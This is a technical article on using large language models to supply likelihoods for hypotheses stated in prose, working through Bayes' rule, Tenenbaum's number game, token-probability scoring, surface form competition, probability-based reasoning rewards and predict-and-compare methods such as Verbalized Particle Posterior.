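# Language models as likelihood functions for theories stated in natural language

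## What it means for a theory in prose to predict data

Bayesian inference revises the probability of a theory when new observations come in. The calculation requires the probability of those observations if the theory were true. One can calculate this probability for a theory written as equations or a computer program. But most theories, such as a diagnosis or a historian's account of why a war began, are written in ordinary prose, which usually comes with no rule for turning it into a probability. Several research groups now get the probability from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. However, the number they get from the model may not be the probability that Bayesian inference requires.

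### Bayes' rule on four numbers

Call the theory a hypothesis, h, and the observations the data, D. Bayes' rule is then

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis under consideration. It is the same for all of them, so it cancels when one compares two:

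P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, and it carries everything that the data contribute to the comparison.

A game from Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* will serve as a running example. A computer program with a hidden rule accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and must work out which others the program accepts. Suppose the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the player is considering two hypotheses, "powers of two" and "even numbers".

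If the rule is "powers of two", there are six candidates (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). Each number drawn had a probability of 1/6, and the four draws together had a probability of (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. If the rule is "even numbers", there are fifty candidates, and the same four draws had a probability of (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The likelihood ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of "powers of two". Both hypotheses fit all four numbers, and "even numbers" has the lower likelihood only because it spreads its probability over more possibilities.

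If a rule accepts |h| numbers and there are n examples, the likelihood is 1/|h|ⁿ when every example obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Smaller hypotheses that fit the examples get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. One example favours "powers of two" over "even" by only 8.3 to 1. Each example adds ln(50/6), or 2.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the log-likelihood ratio, so four examples add 8.48. An online tutorial, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, calls this intuition "suspicious coincidence", since it would be strange for four random draws all to land on powers of two if the rule were merely "even".

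An implausible theory can have a high likelihood. Tenenbaum mentions a contrived rival rule, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". If it excludes both, it accepts only the four numbers the player has seen, so its likelihood is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, which is five times the likelihood of "powers of two". The contrived rule predicts the data better but has a lower prior, which *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a hypothesis's plausibility before any data. If a procedure meant to return a likelihood lowers the rule's score for being contrived, Bayes' rule will count the prior twice.

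Being consistent with data is different from predicting it. Tenenbaum also tried a version of his model in which the likelihood is 1 if all the examples obey the rule and 0 otherwise. In that version, "powers of two" and "even numbers" have the same likelihood however many examples fit both, so the model doesn't capture how people's guesses narrow as they see more examples. Equal likelihoods are correct, however, if someone picks four numbers at random from the whole range and the program then reports that it accepts all four. The chance of picking those numbers is (1/100)⁴ whichever rule is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This arrangement is called weak sampling, and the original one, where the examples come from inside the concept, is called strong sampling. The sentence "the rule is powers of two" doesn't specify which kind of sampling produced the examples.

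The posterior can be close to 1 even when the likelihood is tiny. The likelihood of "powers of two" is below 0.1 per cent, because any particular run of four numbers is improbable. But if the two hypotheses start out equally probable and are the only ones being considered, its posterior is 99.98 per cent. If the player had a strong prior reason to expect "even numbers", say odds of 10,000 to 1, the same data and the same likelihood ratio of 4,800 would leave that hypothesis ahead by about 2 to 1.

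### What a sentence leaves open

The calculation above depends on decisions that the words "powers of two" do not settle. The number 1 is also a power of two (2⁰), and including it gives seven candidates and lowers the ratio to about 2,600. If the program never shows the same number twice, the ratio rises to about 15,400. For these four numbers the choice hardly matters, since the ratio strongly favors "powers of two" either way.

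Whether the rule allows exceptions matters a good deal more. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, uses a likelihood for the same game with an allowance for noise, ε. With probability 1 − ε an example comes from the concept, and with probability ε it comes from anywhere between 1 and 100:

P(x | h) = (1 − ε) × (1/|h| if x obeys h, otherwise 0) + ε × 1/100

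Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 0.05 and the fifth number is 24. Without the allowance for slips, 24 refutes "powers of two", so "even numbers" is the better theory. If the allowance is included, 24 is 39 times as probable under "even numbers", but the five numbers together still favor "powers of two" by about 113 to 1. The result therefore depends on whether someone who says "the rule is powers of two" means to allow for a slip, which the sentence doesn't specify.

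Some hypotheses do not even fix which numbers they cover. After 30, 31 and 33, a natural guess is "numbers around 30", an example that Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, take from earlier experiments. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, compare "around 30" with "between 20 and 40". "Between" has sharp edges. "Around" has none, and it suggests that values close to 30 are more probable than values further off, without indicating by how much. Their model treats "x is around n" as meaning that x lies within some distance y of n, where the listener does not know y. The probability of a value k is then proportional to its prior probability times the probability that y is at least as large as the gap between k and n. If every value, and every width up to n, is equally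 probable beforehand, this works out as

P(x = k | x is around n) = (n − |n − k| + 1) / (n + 1)²

For n = 30, the formula assigns a probability of 3.2 per cent to 30 and 1.7 per cent to 45, and it reaches zero just beyond 0 and 60. "Between 20 and 40" assigns 4.8 per cent to each value in the range and zero to 45. Égré and colleagues devised their formula for a listener who hears one report about one quantity, so applying it to several numbers sampled from a concept is a further choice of interpretation.

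The table shows how much such choices matter. It gives the likelihood ratio of "numbers around 30" against "any number from 1 to 100" for four readings of "around 30", first after three numbers and then after a fourth, 24.

| Reading of "numbers around 30" | After 30, 31, 33 | After 30, 31, 33, 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 to 35, all equally probable | 751 | 0 |
| 20 to 40, all equally probable | 108 | 514 |
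| One fixed width, unknown, from 0 to 30 on either side | 216 | 305 |
| Peaked at 30, by the formula of Égré and colleagues | 29 | 76 |

After three numbers, the strength of the evidence varies by a factor of about 26 between readings of the same phrase. The fourth number refutes the reading that best predicted the first three.

Strictly, then, a likelihood belongs to a hypothesis together with an interpretation of it. If several interpretations are possible, one can average over them, weighting each by how probable it is that the words mean that:

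P(D | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) × P(D | h, i)

The third row of the table does this for the unknown width. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) applies the same idea to whole descriptions of a problem. A language model is given an informal text and writes many formal probabilistic programs, each making the text precise in a different way. In one test, the text described 22 days of rain records, eight of them wet, and mentioned that there might be some kind of pattern. The model wrote 1,024 programs. Many treated each day as independent and put the chance of rain on the next day near 36 per cent, the overall rate. Others let each day depend on the one before and gave about 67 per cent, since the last three days had been wet. One program, which in effect tracked dependence over several days, gave the record a so much higher probability than the others did that it determined the weighted forecast of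 79 per cent.

The quality of an average over interpretations depends on the quality of the interpretations. In another of Domke's tests, the user was almost sure of having a standard US penny. One resulting program concentrated the coin's chance of heads tightly around one half, as one would expect, but another centred it on 0.6, which is hard to defend as a reading of what the user wrote.

### Why keep the prose, and what a language model adds

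Any fixed family of formal hypotheses is narrow, though using one from the start would avoid these problems. Tenenbaum's model of the number game contains 5,083 hypotheses: a few dozen mathematical properties and every interval of consecutive numbers. That is a lot for a game about numbers, but it leaves out "odd numbers, and also 16", which anyone can say and understand. Later systems build hypotheses from a small programming language instead, but as Ellis points out, each needs a language designed for its domain, and inference still takes specialised methods or a lot of computation.

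This narrowness affects ordinary statistics too. A statistician normally picks a family of models first, such as linear regression, and only then uses Bayes' rule to choose within it (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026, *Verbalized Particle Posterior*). A sentence such as "y rises by 2 for each unit of x until x reaches 5, and then stays flat" states both the form of the model and its parameters, so a posterior over sentences covers both. Some hypotheses cannot be formalised at all. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' shopping assistant, the hypotheses are products that a customer might want and the data are the customer's answers to questions. In general, no Python program can express whether a shampoo agrees with an answer. The breadth of natural language is part of its appeal for Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It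 would generate theories to explain data, with explicit uncertainty, and would not pursue goals of its own.

A language model does supply probabilities, though of a particular kind. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and one can build that distribution up a step at a time. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those steps:

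P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

According to *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), the defining goal of a language model is to approximate the true distribution over texts as accurately as possible. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is a different quantity, the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true. Someone who prompts a model with "The rule is powers of two. The first number is" and looks up the probability of "16" is using the probability of a text as a stand-in for the probability of an observation.

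The probability of an observation and the probability of a text reporting it can nearly coincide when the observation is itself a text. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) compares the hypothesis that a grammar produced a sentence with the hypothesis that someone drew its words uniformly from the vocabulary, and uses the language model's distribution to estimate the probability of the sentence under the first hypothesis. In the number game, the observation is a number drawn from a set, and a text that mentions the number may be probable or improbable for reasons unrelated to the draw, such as how often people write about the number 16.

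There are four main ways to get a likelihood out of a language model. One is to put the hypothesis in the prompt and add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the data. Zhang and colleagues have the model predict each observation under the hypothesis, then use a fixed formula to convert its correct and incorrect predictions into a likelihood. For numbers, Ellis has a model translate the hypothesis into a program and computes the likelihood from what the program accepts. The fourth way is to ask the model to judge how well the hypothesis fits the data.

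All of these score a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) can produce the hypotheses. It is a neural network that builds an object piece by piece, here a sentence token by token, and it is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is likelihood times prior, the network samples from the posterior without anyone having to compute P(D), which would require a sum over every possible sentence. With equal priors and perfect training, it would produce "powers of two" about 4,800 times for every time it produced "even numbers". But training does not correct errors in the score, so if the language model overstates the likelihood of one hypothesis tenfold, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will produce that hypothesis ten times too often relative to the others.

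## Scoring a hypothesis by the probability the model gives to the data

The simplest way to get a likelihood from a language model is to read it off the token probabilities. One writes the hypothesis into a prompt, puts the data after it and runs the whole text through the model once. One then discards the token probabilities for the prompt and adds up the logarithms of those for the data:

score(h) = Σₜ ln p(xₜ | prompt with h, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

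where xₜ is the t-th token of the data. After doing the same for a rival hypothesis, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, one subtracts one score from the other. The difference is the estimated log-likelihood ratio, in nats. The prompt's own tokens have to stay out of the sum, because their probability depends on how common the hypothesis is as a piece of English and not on how well it predicts the data.

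In the number game, the prompt might be "A program accepts some whole numbers from 1 to 100. The rule is: powers of two. Numbers picked at random from those it accepts:" and the data "16, 8, 2, 64". The table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic. The "alone" columns give each number's probability as if it came first in the list. The "in sequence" columns give its probability when the earlier numbers are left in the prompt.

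| Number | Alone, "powers of two" | Alone, "even numbers" | In sequence, "powers of two" | In sequence, "even numbers" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Sum of logarithms | −7.01 | −12.94 | −5.81 | −9.66 |

Scoring the numbers alone gives a difference of 5.93 nats, or a likelihood ratio of 375. Scoring them in sequence gives 3.85 nats, or a ratio of 47. The exact ratio is about 4,800.

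### Separate items or one sequence

The two calculations correspond to two ways of factorizing the likelihood:

alone: P(D | h) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | h)

in sequence: P(D | h) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | h, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sequence version is the model's probability for the whole list as a text. The other version treats the items as independent given the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is a complete rule and the draws are independent, the two should agree, because earlier draws add no information about later ones beyond what the rule gives. With a language model they usually won't agree, because the model's predictions also depend on patterns in the earlier items. After "16, 8, 2", for example, 64 is a natural continuation whatever rule the prompt states.

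A small calculation shows how much this can distort the score. Suppose the prompt "even numbers" puts 99 per cent of the model's probability on draws from the even numbers and 1 per cent on draws from the powers of two, while the prompt "powers of two" works perfectly. Scoring each of the four numbers separately then gives a ratio of about 3,600, which is close to the true value. Scoring them in sequence gives a ratio of 98. By the time the model reaches the fourth number, 85 per cent of its probability has moved to the powers of two, even though the prompt is still "even numbers". However long the list gets, the ratio from scoring in sequence can never exceed 1/0.01, or 100, while the ratio from separate scoring keeps growing.

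However, scoring each item separately is wrong when the hypothesis leaves open something that all the items share. For example, "numbers around 30" may have one fixed but unknown width, and the earlier numbers are then legitimate evidence about that width. Scoring each number alone amounts to choosing a new width every time. After 30, 31, 33 and 24, this raises the likelihood ratio of "numbers around 30" to "any number from 1 to 100" from 305 to about 475.

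Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, compared the two factorizations on a related problem. They put known points of a curve into a prompt, optionally with a description in words, and used open models such as Mixtral-8×7B to predict the curve's value at new points. Predicting the new values in sequence gave a better log-likelihood than predicting them separately, in every ordering they tried. On 10 of 12 test functions, the sequence version with Mixtral also beat a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. But the joint probability depends on the order of the points, which it shouldn't if the order carries no information, although the variation over ten random orderings was small. They present the choice of factorization as a trade-off between a valid statistical process and better predictions.

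Their result doesn't show which version to use for comparing hypotheses. Learning from earlier values improves the model's forecasts, but it also pulls the model away from the stated hypothesis. Someone testing whether "even numbers" predicts the data needs the model to keep to "even numbers".

### The string and the observation

The model scores strings, and a string can cover more or less than the observation it reports. For example, if a model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of "2" includes the probability of 20, 22, 24 and every other number that starts with 2. Requeima and colleagues fix this by adding a terminal token after every value, so that the probability of 12 no longer includes the probability of 120 or 1200.

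In the number game, leaving out the terminator would weaken the evidence for "powers of two" over "even numbers". Six of the fifty even numbers start with the digit 2 and six start with 8, while only one of the six powers of two starts with each digit. The likelihood ratio in favor of "powers of two" would therefore fall from 8.3 to 1.4 for each of the numbers 2 and 8, and from about 4,800 to 134 for all four numbers together. In a comma-separated list, the commas act as terminators, but only if the sum includes their probabilities and something also marks the end of the last number.

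The predictions of Requeima and colleagues also got worse as the range of the values widened or included negative numbers, since the model then had to get more digits right, and sometimes a minus sign. They still left the numbers unscaled because they hypothesized that the original scale gives the model information about the problem.

When the data are words, the usual problem is that a single string captures only part of the probability the model gives to its meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different strings for the same thing split its probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one, because very little of its probability for the right country went to that spelling.

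In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 completes "The bar closed because". It gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although both are good answers. Holtzman and colleagues then measured the log-probability of "the bar closed" after each explanation, and it was about −12 in both cases. Both scores were for the same string, so the two explanations were no longer competing with each other for probability.

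The reversed question has the same form as a likelihood, with the explanation in the prompt and one fixed text after it. Scoring a hypothesis by the probability of the data therefore avoids the most obvious kind of surface form competition, an advantage over asking for the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The accuracy results support this less clearly. On a dataset of causes and effects, reversing the questions raised the raw score in four of eight models and lowered it in three, including the largest GPT-3 (from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent). Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original questions were more naturally phrased.

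The competition comes back if the hypothesis affects how the data would be worded. For a text that reports one definite observation,

P(text | h) = P(observation | h) × P(wording | observation, h)

The second factor cancels from the likelihood ratio only if it is the same under both hypotheses. Suppose that after the prompt "powers of two", the model gives half of each number's probability to a form such as "2⁴", but after "even numbers" it always uses plain digits. Under the true rule, "powers of two", the probability of each number in plain digits is halved, so the probability of all four falls by a factor of 16. The likelihood ratio then falls from about 4,800 to 300, even though the model's predictions about which numbers will appear have not changed. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* similarly argues that comparing the probabilities of two strings isolates grammaticality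 only if the other factors match. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

Longer data make such mismatches worse. If the style of one hypothesis raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats, the total over 500 tokens is 10 nats, which multiplies the likelihood by about 22,000. The wording of the prompt can have similar effects.

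### Three corrections and what they assume

A common way to correct for length is to divide the sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens. This can help when the options are texts of different lengths. When every hypothesis is scored on the same data, the number of tokens is the same for each, so dividing by it leaves the ranking unchanged but shrinks the likelihood ratio toward 1. If the four numbers and their terminators take eight tokens, the exact log ratio of 8.48 nats becomes 1.06, and odds of 4,800 to 1 become 2.9 to 1. Combining this smaller ratio with a prior gives the prior far too much weight.

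Normalizing over a fixed answer set works better if the set is small. For each hypothesis, one computes the model's probability for every number from 1 to 100 and divides each by the total. This discards whatever probability the model gives to "2⁴", to words or to numbers out of range. In the example with exponents, it restores the ratio completely, because every number lost half its probability. If the model used exponents only for the larger numbers, normalizing would leave the probability of 64 too low and that of 2 too high. The method assumes that the excluded strings take the same fraction of every answer's probability. It also needs a list of all possible observations, which is easy to make for numbers up to 100 but infeasible for a patient's description of a symptom.

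*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that adding back the missing probability cannot change the top multiple-choice answer if the total probability on other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. This is enough for picking the best answer, but for a likelihood, the probability itself must also be accurate, which the condition doesn't guarantee.

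The remaining correction subtracts the score that the same text gets without the hypothesis:

ln P(D | prompt with h) − ln P(D | prompt without h)

Holtzman and colleagues use this for multiple-choice questions, scoring each answer with the question as context. They divide an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "because". The result measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" no longer ranks lower merely because it is rare. On one science test, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent. The method scored best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 per cent of the datasets, depending on the model's size.

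The correction did badly on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, scoring 53.5 per cent against 77.2 per cent for the average log-probability. Many of the wrong continuations in HellaSwag are strange in themselves. Subtracting the baseline removes the information that would help identify them, because the correction treats the plausibility of a text on its own as a nuisance.

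When we compare hypotheses on the same data, though, the baseline is the same for all of them, so subtracting it doesn't change any likelihood ratio. The subtraction therefore can't correct a wording effect that differs between hypotheses, but it does show whether a hypothesis predicts the data better than no hypothesis.

### What further training does to the probabilities

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or get more answers right. Neither aim requires its probabilities to stay accurate. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a uniformly random integer between 0 and 100. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of its answers from the uniform distribution was 3.37, where 0 would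 be a perfect match. Under such a model, the likelihood of the hypothesis "any number from 1 to 100" would depend on which numbers the model tends to produce. The skew could come from instruction tuning, but also from ordinary text, where numbers starting with 1 are more common. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The effect of training for correct answers is easier to see in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026). They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They measured accuracy and perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token of the correct answer (lower is better). In one of four combinations of model and dataset, rewarding correct answers raised the success rate from 14 to 38 per cent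 but worsened perplexity from 13 to 35. In the other three, perplexity improved but stayed at 8 or more, whereas training on log-probabilities brought it to about 2.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a reward for success hardly distinguishes a model that gives the correct answer probability 0.01 from one that gives it probability 0. When these probabilities are used as likelihoods, the observation counts against a hypothesis at 0.01 but refutes it at 0. A model can therefore get better at answering questions and still be poor at scoring hypotheses.

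### Training on the score

Researchers have also used token scores to find good hypotheses, not only to compare given ones. Automatic prompt search is an early example. An instruction such as "give the opposite of each word" is a hypothesis about how outputs depend on inputs, so the probability the model gives to the known outputs is a natural score for it. According to Hu and colleagues, the methods of the time relied on hand-written instructions and inverted prompts to produce such hypotheses.

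They replaced this with a GFlowNet, the kind of sampler that produces each text in proportion to its score. In their notation, X is a question or a cause, Y is an answer or an effect, and Z is the unseen text that connects them. If X is "The cat was hungry" and Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", then Z might be "She ate a mouse". The score of Z is the model's probability for the three texts joined together:

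reward(Z) = p(XZY) = p(X) × p(Z | X) × p(Y | XZ)

The first factor is the same for every Z, the second is a prior, and the third is the likelihood, obtained by summing token log-probabilities as above. A perfectly trained sampler therefore draws Z from the language model's posterior. This posterior may differ from those obtained from the model in other ways.

Hu and colleagues trained GPT-J to do integer arithmetic with a calculator, using only 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 further questions with answers. The GFlowNet version solved 95 per cent of new problems with three numbers, 75 per cent with four and 41 per cent with five, although the training data contained no problems with five. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 72, 20 and 13 per cent. Reinforcement learning that maximized the reward reached only 31, 14 and 6 per cent, and it produced texts with high rewards that weren't valid calls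 to the calculator. In a second test, the model had to decide whether a film review was subjective, with Z as the reason. With 10 labelled examples, the GFlowNet version was right 71 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead.

The factor p(Z | X) reintroduces surface form competition, this time among wordings of the hypothesis. "Powers of two" and "numbers of the form 2ⁿ" split the prior probability of a single idea, and longer wordings get less of it. Sampling therefore works better than searching for the single best string, because draws of different wordings all count toward the same idea.

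A larger body of work from 2025 and 2026 trains models to reason by using the probability of a known answer as the reward. Such training normally needs a verifier, a program or a second model that checks whether the final answer is right. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without one. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model write its reasoning z for a question x, then inserts the reference answer y* and takes its probability as the reward:

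reward(z) = p(y* | x, z)

In VeriFree, a training method from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning serves as the hypothesis and the answer as the data. If only one string counts as correct, the probability the model gives to that string after the reasoning equals the average reward from sampling many answers and checking each for an exact match, and it is less noisy than the sampled estimate. The last character before the answer can merge with what follows into a different token, so Zhou and colleagues end the reasoning one character early. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3 to 46.9 per cent, and training with a verifier raised it to 47.0.

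The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very low. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RLPR* of an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If a synonym raises the first to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They use the mean as the reward. When they replaced it with the likelihood of the sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 per cent.

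The mean is a good training signal, but it isn't a likelihood. Once 24 follows the first four numbers, "powers of two" without exceptions has a likelihood of zero, but the mean of its five probabilities is 0.13, far above the 0.02 for "even numbers". Averaging limits how much one low probability can reduce the reward, so a hypothesis is not penalized heavily when the data contain an unexpected synonym, or when they refute it.

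Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the answer gets without any reasoning, then clip the result to between 0 and 1. Without this step, performance on TheoremQA fell by 2.7 points. If training only compares responses to the same question, the subtracted baseline cancels, as it does when comparing hypotheses, so the gain probably comes from the clipping. Clipping gives a score of 0 to all reasoning that does worse than no reasoning, however much worse it does.

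At an average of −1.29 nats per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that plain probability, used as a reward, gave the model nothing to learn from on such long texts. The sum of log-probabilities was the only reward that worked in all their settings. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses this sum, because it distinguishes degrees of support, while a verifier returns only right or wrong.

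On proofs, however, training with the log-probability reward shortened one model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9. The trained model then predicted the proofs no better than a model trained to write them without reasoning (both had a perplexity of 3.04). Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no full explanation for this, but they mention an earlier experiment, with roughly ten times as much training, in which reasoning did eventually help.

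The best evidence that these scores measure what they should is Yu and colleagues' comparison with human labels. Annotators marked responses to 100 questions, half of them mathematical, as correct or incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that on the general questions, the mean-probability score reached about 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a trained verifier model. It adds that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that the same method scores differently in papers that grade the answers differently.

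It is not clear how far this success carries over to hypotheses. Reasoning usually ends by stating its answer, so the model can give the reference answer a high probability just by copying it. But a hypothesis such as "The rule is powers of two" doesn't contain the number 64. To give 64 the right probability, the model has to work out which numbers the rule allows and spread its probability evenly over them. The GPT-J experiment suggests that it may not spread the probability evenly.

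## Having the model predict under the hypothesis and counting its errors

A likelihood can also come from a model's answers, without using its token probabilities. In this method, called predict-and-compare, the model receives the hypothesis and an input and predicts what one should observe if the hypothesis is true. A program compares each prediction with the actual observation, and a fixed formula turns the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions into a likelihood.

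Zhang and colleagues use two such formulas. When the observations are labels, such as "accepted" and "rejected", the formula is

ln P(D | h) = hits × ln(1 − ε) + misses × ln ε

with ε, the assumed error rate, set to 0.05. When the observations are numbers, it is

ln P(D | h) = −(1/2τ) × Σₘ (yₘ − f(xₘ; h))²

where f(xₘ; h) is the model's prediction for the input xₘ, yₘ is the observed value and τ is 1. This is the log-likelihood for normally distributed errors with variance τ, minus a constant that is the same for every hypothesis.

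Suppose one hypothesis gets 16 of 20 labels right and its rival gets 12. With ε = 0.05, their log-likelihoods are −12.8 and −24.6. The difference is 4 × ln 19, or 11.8 nats, so the first hypothesis is about 130,000 times as probable as the second if they started out equally probable. This ratio is large for a difference of four items because an ε of 0.05 implies about one error in 20, and both hypotheses make many more. With ε = 0.2, the ratio is 256. If each hypothesis has its own unknown error rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the ratio is only 26. The first hypothesis ranks higher in each case, but a strong prior for the second could outweigh a ratio of 26 and not one of 130,000. Zhang and colleagues did not test other values of ε.

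### What the method gains and loses

Predict-and-compare works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. It mostly avoids token scoring's problems with wording, since a program can treat "16" and "2⁴" as the same answer. With two labels, the probabilities (0.95 and 0.05) also add up to 1 without correction. With more labels, one has to divide ε among the wrong ones.

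With this method, a hypothesis can no longer express uncertainty. For example, the earlier record covers 22 days, eight of them wet. Under the hypothesis "each day has a 36 per cent chance of rain", a model asked for a single prediction for each day should always answer "dry", which gives 14 hits and 8 misses. The formula then gives the record a probability about 29,000 times lower than the hypothesis does. The hypothesis "it never rains" leads to the same predictions, so it gets the same score.

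Counting errors also loses the size principle. In the number game, both "powers of two" and "even numbers" predict that the program accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64, so each gets four hits and the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 4,800. A ratio of 1 is correct under weak sampling but not under strong sampling, where the examples are drawn from inside the concept. To separate the two hypotheses, the player would need an even number that the program rejects, such as 10. Each such number would count 19 to 1 against "even numbers".

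A low score is also ambiguous. Sixteen correct predictions out of 20 could come from a rule that is right four times in five, or from a perfect rule that the model misapplies one time in five. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that language models were good at proposing rules when a separate program applied them, but had trouble applying the same rules themselves. With numerical data, a single slip can lower the score a lot, because the formula squares the error. If an arithmetic mistake puts the model's prediction off by 10, the hypothesis loses 50 nats, as much as it would lose for 17 wrong labels.

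### Keeping ten hypotheses at once

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Particle Posterior, builds on *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024), in which one language model makes predictions from a hypothesis in prose and a second call to a model revises the hypothesis after seeing the errors. Verbalized Machine Learning keeps a single hypothesis and accepts every revision, so a bad revision can replace a good hypothesis. In one run, the hidden rule was that a sequence of four integers contains a zero, but the method ended with a rule about two identical, non-adjacent integers and got 36.7 per cent of the test items right.

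Verbalized Particle Posterior keeps ten hypotheses and uses the likelihood in one of two ways. The Metropolis–Hastings version compares each revision with the old hypothesis by their likelihood ratio on the current batch of ten items. It always accepts the revision if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. It therefore accepts a revision with one fewer hit about 5 per cent of the time. The sequential Monte Carlo version weights each hypothesis based on its likelihood on the latest 40 items. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones and has the model rewrite the copies. Early on, it flattens the weights by taking the tenth root of the likelihood, which would reduce a ratio of 130,000 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

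The experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 100 training items per task and three random seeds. The table gives the mean squared error for the first three tasks (lower is better) and the percentage of correct labels for the rest. "Best of five" is the run that did best on the test data, and nobody could identify that run in practice.

| Task | One run of the earlier method | Five runs, combined equally | Best of five | Metropolis–Hastings | Sequential Monte Carlo |
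| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 8.68 | 4.54 | 5.87 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Quadratic curve | 74.77 | 28.31 | 4.44 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Sine curve | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Two clusters of points | 80.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Two circles | 97.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of four integers is even | 87.2 | 67.2 | 100 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Contains a zero | 78.3 | 91.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

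The likelihood's contribution is clearest on the even-sum task. With one seed, only one of five runs found the rule and the other four were close to guessing, so an equal vote missed the right answer. Weighting by likelihood recovers it, but so would any score that rises with the number of correct predictions, and there is no comparison with choosing the run with the fewest training errors. The results support the ranking of hypotheses, but they are little evidence on whether a ratio of 130,000 should have been 26.

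Zhang and colleagues say the Metropolis–Hastings version does better because it rejects bad revisions. Without that step, accuracy on the even-sum task fell from 97.2 to 75.0 per cent. However, they report three different averages, 97.2, 90.6 and 75.6 per cent, for the full version with ten hypotheses on this task. The lowest is almost the same as the result without rejection, so three seeds are too few to measure the effect.

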